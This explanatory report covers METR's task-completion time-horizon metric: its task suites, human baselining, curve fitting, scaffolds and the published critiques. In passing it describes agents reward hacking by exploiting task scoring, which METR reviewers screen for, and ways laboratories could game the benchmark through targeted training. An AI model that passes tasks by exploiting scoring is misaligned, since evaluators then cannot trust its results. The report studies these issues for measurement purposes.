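# METR's time-horizon metric: how it is measured, what is disputed, and how laboratories, forecasters and governments use it

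## What the time horizon measures and where it came from

The task-completion time horizon measures what an AI system can do, stated in human working time. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, proposed it in March 2025. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, more often on shorter tasks, and less often on longer ones.

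Laboratories report METR's time-horizon figure in system cards, the reports on capabilities, tests and risks that they publish with new models. Forecasters extend its trend to future dates, and governments cite it. A New York Times report of April 2026, reprinted by The Indian Express, described METR's chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, told the newspaper that the evaluations had been hugely influential. METR itself, on its fundraising page *Why donate?*, calls the research "central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative impacts". Critics dispute the tasks used to measure the time horizon, how well the figure reflects ordinary work, and the extension of its trend into the future.

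### The trouble with benchmarks

The usual way to compare AI models is by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave several reasons for wanting a different measure. Many benchmarks consist of artificial problems rather than work that anyone would pay for. Some test makers choose problems because current models get them wrong, which biases comparisons with people. Benchmarks also saturate, often within a year or two, meaning that models solve so many of the problems that the scores no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

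Test scores also lack a common unit. A rise from 40% to 50% on a test shows that a model has improved, but not by how much, since the extra ten points may come from trivial problems or very hard ones. Scores on one test also can't be converted into scores on another. Kwa and colleagues mention GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025. A test easy enough to measure what GPT-2 could do would be too easy to measure the later model's abilities.

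METR also wanted to explain a gap in what models could do. In its announcement of the metric, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, it observed that models already beat experts on most exam-style questions but could not carry out a substantial project or reliably do the work of a remote assistant. METR's explanation was that agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by running commands on a computer, seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any single step. If that is right, the length of a task is a natural scale for its difficulty, and minutes and hours are units that everyone already understands.

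On METR's tasks, the time a person needs is a good guide to how hard the task is for a model. The models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than 4 minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about 4 hours. When Kwa and colleagues regressed the models' success rate on the logarithm of human time, they obtained an R² of about 0.8, which means that human time accounted for roughly four fifths of the variation. The metric depends on this relationship, which METR has shown for the tasks it chose. Human time is not a general guide to how hard a task is for a machine, since multiplying two long numbers takes a person several minutes and a computer almost no time.

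The idea is older than METR's metric. Richard Ngo had proposed rating AI systems by how much time human experts are given to do the same work, which he called "t-AGI", and Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra had discussed similar concepts in writing about when powerful AI might arrive. Cotra has since joined METR. In 2025, METR turned the idea into a measurement by giving people and AI agents the same tasks, timing the people, and comparing the results.

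### What a horizon of an hour means

In March 2025, METR reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models available, had a 50% horizon of about an hour (56 minutes in METR's table for its original tasks, with a confidence interval from 28 to 94). It also found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2's was about two seconds. METR projected that if the trend held, in under five years agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

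One of METR's roughly hour-long tasks is to write a short program that converts data files from one format to another. The agent must work out the conversion rules from example files. The task takes a skilled person 56 minutes.

A model that succeeds "half the time" falls somewhere between one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, and one that has an even chance on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR keeps its current figures, illustrates this with GPT-5, whose horizon on the original tasks was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

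A model that succeeds only half the time is not reliable in the everyday sense, so METR also computes an 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. In its announcement, METR wrote that the best models of the day could do some tasks of several hours but could reliably complete only tasks of up to a few minutes.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

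A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours. Readers most often misread it as meaning that an AI system can work alone for two hours and then has to stop. Careful journalists make this mistake too. The New York Times report said that what one really wanted to know about agents was "how long they could work before getting stuck". According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they write in one go what a programmer builds up by trial and error. An agent may therefore finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. It may also run all night on a task and fail, which would not lengthen its horizon.

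The time horizon also depends on whose time is measured. METR gives the people it times the same instructions as the agents, and they have no prior familiarity with the task. A two-hour time horizon therefore refers to two hours of work by a new hire or freelance contractor, not by someone who has worked on the project for years. When METR tested this on a few fixes to its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A software manager who reads "two hours" as two hours of a senior colleague's work will considerably overestimate the model's ability.

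METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with a clear goal and a result that a program can check. A two-hour horizon on these tasks does not measure whether a model can do other work that takes a person two hours, such as drafting a contract or calming an angry client. METR expects that horizons across all economically valuable tasks would range over several orders of magnitude.

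METR also requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split up, so stringing short tasks together doesn't make a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. METR's prototypical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

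### METR and the laboratories

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began in 2023, when its staff left another AI safety nonprofit to become an outside evaluator of leading models. It had about 30 people in April 2026, according to the New York Times. METR says it studies the most advanced agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. This partly explains its choice of programming and machine-learning tasks. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the newspaper that runaway growth in machine intelligence would most likely come from automating AI R&D, the programming and machine-learning work that goes into building better AI systems.

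METR relies on donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, and its later supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and The Pew Charitable Trusts. It also receives public money. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a donor, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of METR's income. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of the leading laboratories or at their direction. Its rule on employee donations used to be looser. Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder and chief executive and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual laboratory employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. In the same post, she conceded that METR was not immune from conflicting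 incentives.

METR does accept free computing credit and access from the laboratories. The credit comes as tokens, the fragments of text that companies count to measure use of their models, and METR describes the amount as significant. METR uses its access to test some models before their public release, and it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

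This dependence threatens METR's published horizons for public models less than the rest of its work. Anyone can buy access to a public model, and METR's stated policy is to publish an estimate once the model is out and METR can stand behind the number. METR has also released its data and analysis code, so outsiders can refit the curves, although some of the tasks remain private.

METR's work inside a laboratory is more exposed to pressure from the company. In November 2026 METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was running, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) pointed out that companies decide whether to grant such access. According to the magazine, one co-author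 received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. One author of the original horizon paper had moved to Anthropic, according to a version that lists his affiliation. A METR staff member replied that the group considers it extremely important to minimise such pressures, so it takes no money from laboratories and tries to be open about the terms of its investigations.

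Readers of any time-horizon estimate for an unreleased model therefore have reason to ask who decided what METR could test and publish, although none of this is evidence that METR has biased an estimate.

### From the preprint to TH2

METR published the preprint and its announcement on 19 March 2025, with a suite of 170 tasks that it now calls TH1. It added o3 in April, GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.5 in December. The paper then appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. The conference version, by Kwa and colleagues, changed "Long Tasks" in the announcement's title to "Long Software Tasks", which describes more accurately what they measured.

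On 29 January 2026 METR replaced the suite with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks and more than twice as many tasks as the old suite that take a person eight hours or longer. For OpenAI's o3, METR (2026) gives a horizon of 94 minutes on the old suite and 121 on the new, and the conference paper gives about 110. A horizon is incomplete without its suite and date, because estimates for the same model differ.

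Within about a month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The time horizon was meant to outlast benchmarks that saturate, but it had the same problem in about a year. Its advantage is that METR can add longer tasks and keep measuring in hours, whereas the successor to a saturated conventional benchmark starts a new scale. The old and new figures are comparable to the extent that the two sets of tasks are alike, and METR thinks the tasks it added for TH1.1 probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

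Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced the next replacement, TH2, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

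METR follows the same steps with each of these suites. It selects the tasks, pays skilled people to attempt them, and times the attempts. Where it has no usable attempt, it estimates the time. It then connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs the loop of action and response, and runs the resulting agent on each task several times. Reviewers check the runs for successes that the agent got by exploiting the scoring. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It estimates a doubling time from the horizons of many models and their release dates. Laboratories then quote the horizon figures in system cards, forecasters extend the trend to future dates, and officials copy the figures into reports.

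## Choosing the tasks and timing the people

METR drew the 170 tasks of TH1 from three collections. The largest is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. TH1 includes 97 HCAST tasks, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular dynamics simulation. Each task comes with written instructions, some starting files and a program that scores the result, and an agent can do all of them by typing commands. Kwa and colleagues expect someone with a few years' experience in the relevant field to manage most HCAST tasks, and did not choose them to be as hard as possible.

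RE-Bench contributes seven problems in machine-learning research, all rated at eight hours. In one, the agent receives a language model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text) are in the wrong order, and must recover as much of the model's original performance as it can. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of 66 single-step tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds. A typical task is to choose which of four files, including credentials.txt and main.py, is most likely to contain a password.

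METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure old models. GPT-3 failed every HCAST and RE-Bench task, while models from GPT-4 onwards get nearly every SWAA task right. The earliest points on METR's chart therefore come from questions that take people seconds, and the recent ones depend almost entirely on HCAST and RE-Bench. METR's staff wrote the SWAA tasks before running any model on them, and afterwards dropped five of the original 71 because more than one person had failed them. TH1 has few tasks between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes, so it measures horizons in that range poorly.

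### How METR times people

METR hires outside contractors as baseliners for HCAST and RE-Bench. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR gives them the same computing environment as the agents and records their screens and voices to prevent cheating. They may not use AI tools on HCAST. They work towards a target score, which is also the pass mark for agents, and METR offers them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

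For RE-Bench, METR gave the baseliners eight hours, told them to get the best score they could, and let them use AI tools. METR therefore rates every RE-Bench task at eight hours, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked between seven and nine hours. For SWAA, METR's own employees answered the questions in a web application built for precise timing, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which is longer than some SWAA tasks take.

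Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the other, longer tasks.

A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For *n* successful attempts, METR multiplies the *n* times together and takes the *n*th root:

*t*(task) = (*t*₁ × *t*₂ × … × *t*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

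A task's human time is the geometric mean of the baseliners' times. If one baseliner needs an hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours, whereas the ordinary mean would be two and a half. People's times on a task are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so a slow person may take several times as long as a typical one. The geometric mean gives the slow person less weight, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts the models' success better than the ordinary mean does.

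METR leaves out failed attempts partly because it has too few attempts per task to work out how a person's chance of success grows with the time spent. It also judged that many people failed for reasons that do not apply to models, such as boredom or the chance to earn more by moving on to another task. But when a person gives up after six hours, METR discards the information that the task would take them longer than that. Baseliners often fail more than half the time on long tasks. Kwa and colleagues therefore expect their human times for these tasks to be too short, which would make the horizons of the best models too short as well.

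The times of short tasks are also hard to interpret because they include more than problem-solving. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task rated at ten minutes may therefore involve less than three minutes of problem-solving.

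### Tasks that nobody has timed

When METR has no valid timing for a task, its researchers estimate the human time from trial runs that did not follow the baselining rules and from the measured times of similar tasks. In TH1 they did this for 21 tasks, all from HCAST. In TH1.1, the enlarged suite of January 2026, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The horizons of the best models of 2026 fall in this range, so they depend heavily on METR's judgement of how long such tasks take people.

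Korenblit, a data science student who reanalysed METR's data, cites a comment that about 60% of such estimates fall within a factor of three of the measured time. If that is right, a task rated at 12 hours could easily take under 4 hours or over 36. Korenblit reported that allowing for errors of this size did not change the fitted results much.

Kwa and colleagues checked the time estimates in SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of repairs to open-source software. Four tasks that its annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes took METR's baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours. The annotators were estimating for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's baseliners had not, so part of the gap on the easy tasks comes from unfamiliarity rather than poor estimates.

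### Self-contained tasks with automatic scoring

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that evaluators who need a mechanical verdict of success or failure choose clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and require working with other people. The goals may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree afterward about whether someone did the job well.

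METR concedes most of this. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that no task involves other agents and that the surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them. Few tasks meaningfully limit resources, and few can be failed through a single mistake. They left out tasks with that last feature partly to save money, because people fail them more often and METR would need more attempts to get a valid time. The bias is partly built into the method, since METR can only time tasks that have a definite end and that someone new to them can finish. METR has rated its tasks for messiness, its term for the missing features, and models do worse on the messier tasks than task length predicts.

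### Contractors and maintainers

METR compared contractors with the maintainers of its own code on work that it had not filtered for automatic scoring. It timed the maintainers on five recent issues, which are requests for a repair or a change, and then gave issues to its contractors and to three models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Maintainers graded the results as they would grade a colleague's work. A solution scored 0 if it needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed changes before it could be accepted, 0.75 if it was acceptable with small blemishes, and 1 if they could accept it unchanged.

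METR split one issue into two and obtained both times for four of the resulting six pieces of work:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting step that stops with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Reweighting runs in the error calculation | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| One half of the split issue (in a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
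| Simple comments in ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. The ten-file issue took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the models never completed it in about 30 runs. That would be strange for a five-minute task, but not for one that takes 93 minutes. The contractors often did not know the project's tools, whereas the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase.

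METR's conclusion that horizons correspond better to the work of a newcomer is therefore plausible, but the ratio between newcomers' and maintainers' times is unreliable. It comes from four comparisons, and in three of them the maintainer needed only five minutes. A newcomer may need an hour to understand the code even for a small repair, so the ratio should shrink as the work gets longer. It is lowest for the one 20-minute issue in the table. METR has no contractor time for the only issue that took a maintainer several hours (235 minutes), so the data don't justify dividing a 16-hour horizon by 5 or 18 to get a maintainer's time.

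### How few tasks decide a score

A model nearly always solves tasks far below its horizon and nearly always fails tasks far above it, so the tasks in between largely determine where METR places the horizon. In the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, Shashwat Goel counted just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that contained the horizons of the best models of 2025. According to Goel, most HCAST tasks in this range are either machine-learning engineering or cybersecurity contests in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Because the HCAST paper describes what each task is about, a laboratory that wanted a longer horizon could generate or buy training data for those skills.

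Goel showed that a laboratory could do this but did not show that one had done it to raise its horizon. A model trained this way really would be better at machine-learning engineering and security contests, but its horizon would be a poor guide to its ability at other software work, which is what most readers want to know.

The small number of tasks makes the estimates imprecise even if nobody games them. In a March 2026 note on sources of error, METR (2026) acknowledged that about 230 tasks have to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours. The kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length therefore have a large influence on the result, and the error is often a factor of two in both directions. METR has tried to reduce this error by adding tasks. With TH1.1 it increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the confidence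 interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, which METR still called very wide. Lee reported that David Rein of METR had described the measurement on Twitter as "extremely noisy."

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single horizon. If a suite happens to contain too many easy tasks of a certain length, the horizons of all the models rise together and the rate of growth stays about the same. This argument does not cover targeted training, which could raise the horizons of later models but not earlier ones.

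### Who the baseliners were

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the sample of people METR timed. Quoting the HCAST paper, he notes that METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 140 participants made about four attempts each, which gave METR roughly three successful timings per task. Witkin calls it unscientific to generalise from so few people, all from one social circle, to software engineers in general.

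The sample is too small to give a precise time for any one task, but its bias does not obviously lengthen the models' horizons. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would shorten the human times and therefore the models' horizons. The baseliners' unfamiliarity with the tasks lengthens both. If all the baseliners were twice as fast as typical professionals, METR's horizons would be half as long as they should be, but the doubling time would not change.

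Witkin also finds it bizarre that METR paid baseliners by the hour, since they earned more the longer they took. He gives the rates as $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. A baseliner who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time of everyone who tried the task, and the fastest also received the full hourly rate multiplied by that average. If the average time was two hours and the rate was $100, someone who succeeded in four hours would earn $500, or $125 an hour, while someone who succeeded in one hour and was the fastest would earn $400. Working slowly was therefore worthwhile only for a baseliner who had nothing else to do. Kwa and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which baseliners guessed or gave up early so that they could start on a task with better expected earnings.

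Witkin's complaint about contamination is stronger, because about a third of HCAST tasks have solutions on the public internet that models may have seen in training. He could match 35 of the 46 task families in TH1 to the HCAST paper's list of risks. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. METR (2026) has since compared results with and without the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of the enlarged suite, and found most models' 50% horizons similar. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40% without them. METR attributed this to the model's high scores on RE-Bench, which seemed legitimate. The comparison is reassuring about the public tasks, but it may miss private tasks that METR built around problems with published solutions. The drop for Opus 4.6 also illustrates Goel's point, since removing a small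 part of the suite changed the horizon so much.

METR has also pointed to similar trends on other groups' benchmarks. In a comment on the online publication Transformer, Witkin replied that annotators guessed many of the human times for those benchmarks, and that laboratories train their models heavily for all of them. He argued that agreement between benchmarks with the same faults is weak evidence that any of them is right.

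### What errors in human time do to a horizon

METR treats each task's human time as a precisely known number. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis without that assumption on 29 November 2026 in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The new version accounts for the small number of attempts per task and for tasks whose times were only estimated. The code is public, and the author says AI wrote practically all of it.

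Allowing for these uncertainties widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. This is a small change given how rough the individual times are, probably because errors that differ from task to task partly cancel out. Errors shared by all tasks do not cancel, and ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's times were all off in the same direction by as much as one baseliner typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of two hours could then really be 52 minutes or over four and a half hours. Counting the failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, which supports METR's suspicion that leaving them out makes its figures too low.

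The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for one possible bias, and has asked METR to share it. METR tries to match baseliners to suitable tasks. If it gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people, the human times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and METR would have understated how fast horizons grow.

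### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, object to using human time at all as the vertical axis of METR's chart. They praise METR's tasks, among them a payment-processing problem with a 3,000-word specification that took people an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. But they argue that the time a person takes to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length. They also find it unclear what time to assign to writing a song, since Bob Dylan wrote some in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade. GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes on METR's chart, but Marcus and Davis thought one could probably assemble a reasonable set of tasks averaging 30 seconds, and another averaging 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. In May 2026, Marcus repeated in *Misplaced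 panic over AI progress* that he and Davis saw problems in how METR had conceived the measure.

In one of METR's own experiments, a change that made a task harder for people made it easier for OpenAI's o1. The task, from HCAST, is to search a collection of documents for a fact in a particular report. Kwa and colleagues gave the files and folders meaningless names and no longer told the solver which report to look in. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the report's name exactly as the question gave it, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed.

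Despite such cases, human time predicts difficulty fairly well on average across the TH1 tasks, and METR needs it to do so only on average. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) instead estimated the shape of the line from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using item-response theory, which estimates task difficulty and model ability together. The line was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time that baseliners spend reading instructions may partly explain the flat section.

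Human time can also miss what makes a particular task hard. After allowing for task length and each model's overall ability, Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. The average correlation was 0.38, so the tasks have some common source of difficulty that human time does not capture. The forum analysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* also found that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty.

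Marcus and Davis are therefore right, as METR accepts, that a different set of tasks could have given GPT-4 a different time horizon. But they go too far in calling the number completely arbitrary. On a fixed set of tasks, the time people take ranks the tasks by difficulty well enough to compare models, though it cannot predict whether a model will solve any particular task.

### When people fail too

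METR's baseliners failed almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated the baseliners' 50% horizon the same way they do for models and got about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid the baseliners to work for up to eight hours on a task. In the same paper, o3 has a horizon of about 110 minutes, so by this measure it had already overtaken the professionals. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because many of the failures seemed to result from how METR paid the baseliners.

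The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure that accounts for human failures. METR requires a 50% success rate at every task length, even where people do not reach it. The human-relative horizon is instead the longest task length at which a model still succeeds more often than the baseliners. Suppose that people succeed in 30% of their attempts at 16-hour tasks and a model succeeds in 35%. METR would put the model's 50% horizon below 16 hours, but the human-relative horizon would be at least 16 hours. The human-relative horizon is the longer of the two whenever the model's success rate drops to the baseliners' rate at a level below 50%.

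In METR's data, this measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The post's author concluded, with substantial uncertainty, that models would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

The argument gives a fair reason not to treat a 50% success rate on day-long tasks as mediocre, since skilled contractors did no better. But the human-relative horizon depends on the part of METR's data that METR trusts least. If better incentives had persuaded people to keep trying, they would have succeeded more often on long tasks, and the models would have fallen behind them at a shorter task length. Also, when the success rates of people and a model decline at nearly the same pace as tasks get longer, a small error in either rate greatly changes the length at which the model falls behind.

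## Running a model and turning its results into a horizon

Once the tasks have human completion times, METR's staff connect a model to a scaffold and try it on a small development set of tasks. They choose the scaffold that suits the model and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model with that scaffold on a separate, larger test set, so that they do not tune the set-up to the tasks used to measure the model. For a model with public weights, METR must also find a hosting company that runs it reliably and stores no data, because the private tasks could otherwise leak.

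METR makes six independent runs on each task. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, reports in *METR Time Horizons* that earlier evaluations used about eight. In each run the agent works until it finishes or reaches a limit on tokens or time, and the run counts as either a success or a failure. The thousand or so runs should take about a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks or a task needs repair.

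METR then looks for reward hacking, in which the agent passes by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. For a model that cheats often, these decisions can change the horizon considerably. Staff also check whether the agent had enough tokens, since an agent that runs out may fail a task it could have done.

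### How much the scaffold matters

Many programmers use AI models through Claude Code or Codex, scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. If the models performed much better in the companies' scaffolds, METR's horizons would be too short.

ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and takes the next. Triframe calls the model several times before each action. One call suggests a strategy, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The agent then carries out the highest-rated proposal. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start subordinate agents to plan or search the code. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do.

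In February 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those from its usual scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. To allow for chance, it repeated the analysis on many samples drawn at random from the existing results, a method called bootstrapping. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR considered neither difference statistically significant.

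The products may have done no better because their makers designed them to work with a person who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was present. In one task that allowed only a few queries to a function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code several times used most of them in a script that did not print the results.

METR also checked whether Claude Code had needed more tokens by raising the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. METR did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for Codex, but doubts that it would more than double the horizon. A doubling would still be a large effect, about as large as the usual error in a horizon. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a big general advantage for the companies' scaffolds than against an advantage for a particular pairing of model and scaffold.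 In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, which suggests that some pairings do have an advantage.

When METR moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed, it compared models' horizons in both. On the TH1 tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164. Of five models, only o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly differently in the two systems. On the enlarged suite, the horizons of the three models that METR ran in both differed by only a few minutes. A 20% difference between the horizons of two models that METR ran with different software is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable.

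### The fitted curve

METR fits a separate curve to each model's results. If *t* is a task's human time in minutes and *p* is the predicted chance of success, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, or log-odds. The log-odds fall by *b* each time the human time doubles, so a large *b* means a steep curve. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the log-odds are zero and the horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes.

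METR's software chooses the *a* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that are similar to many others. The 228 tasks of TH1.1 belong to about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks, and each task in a family of *n* has a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of 16 therefore counts four times as much as a family of one, rather than 16 times. Without weighting, a model could gain a lot from being good at one kind of problem that comes in many versions, but METR found that dropping the weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

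METR calculates the confidence interval by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again each time. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, METR (2026) reported a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

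A model's horizon depends on its results at all task lengths, so Epoch AI is wrong when it says at one point in its summary that the horizon comes from the longest task a model can complete. In *How to game the METR plot*, Goel gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. It solved none of the tasks that take two to four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

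### GPT-5 as an example

On TH1, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which is enough to recover its curve. The log-odds of success are ln 4 = 1.386 at 80% and 0 at 50%. Human time doubles log₂(137/25) = 2.454 times between 25 and 137 minutes, so *b*, the drop in log-odds per doubling, is 1.386/2.454, or about 0.565.

The curve now predicts GPT-5's chance of success on a task of any length. A one-hour task is 1.19 doublings shorter than the horizon, so its log-odds are 0.565 × 1.19 = 0.67, which means odds of about 1.96 to 1, or a 66% chance of success. An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer than the horizon, so its log-odds are −1.02 and the chance of success is about 26%.

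These percentages are averages over many tasks, and few individual tasks have a success rate near 50%. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third, because the time a person needs for a task leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model. Of two tasks that each take a person two hours, one may need only routine code that the model writes correctly every time, while the other depends on a detail that it always overlooks. The model gets mixed results only when success depends on choices that vary from run to run.

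Drew Nguyen and Fithian measured how strongly runs of the same task agree. If runs were independent and succeeded with the probability given by the curve, about 60% of the sets of runs on a task would be all successes or all failures, mostly because many tasks are far from a model's horizon. The actual figure is 83%. Eight runs of one task therefore provide much less information than single runs of eight different tasks. It also means that a model will often fail again when a user retries a failed task.

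### Higher standards of success

Marcus objects that "50% is a low bar" and that a chart of 50% horizons does not measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. When commentators said in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had broken METR's chart, he replied that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success and more at 95%. Witkin points out that 80% horizons are much shorter than 50% horizons, though they have grown at a similar rate.

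METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, which it says would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. To detect one failure in a hundred, a suite would need several hundred varied tasks in each range of lengths, but TH1.1 has only 228 in total. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If scoring mistakes made 2% of them impossible, no model could succeed 99% of the time at any length, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

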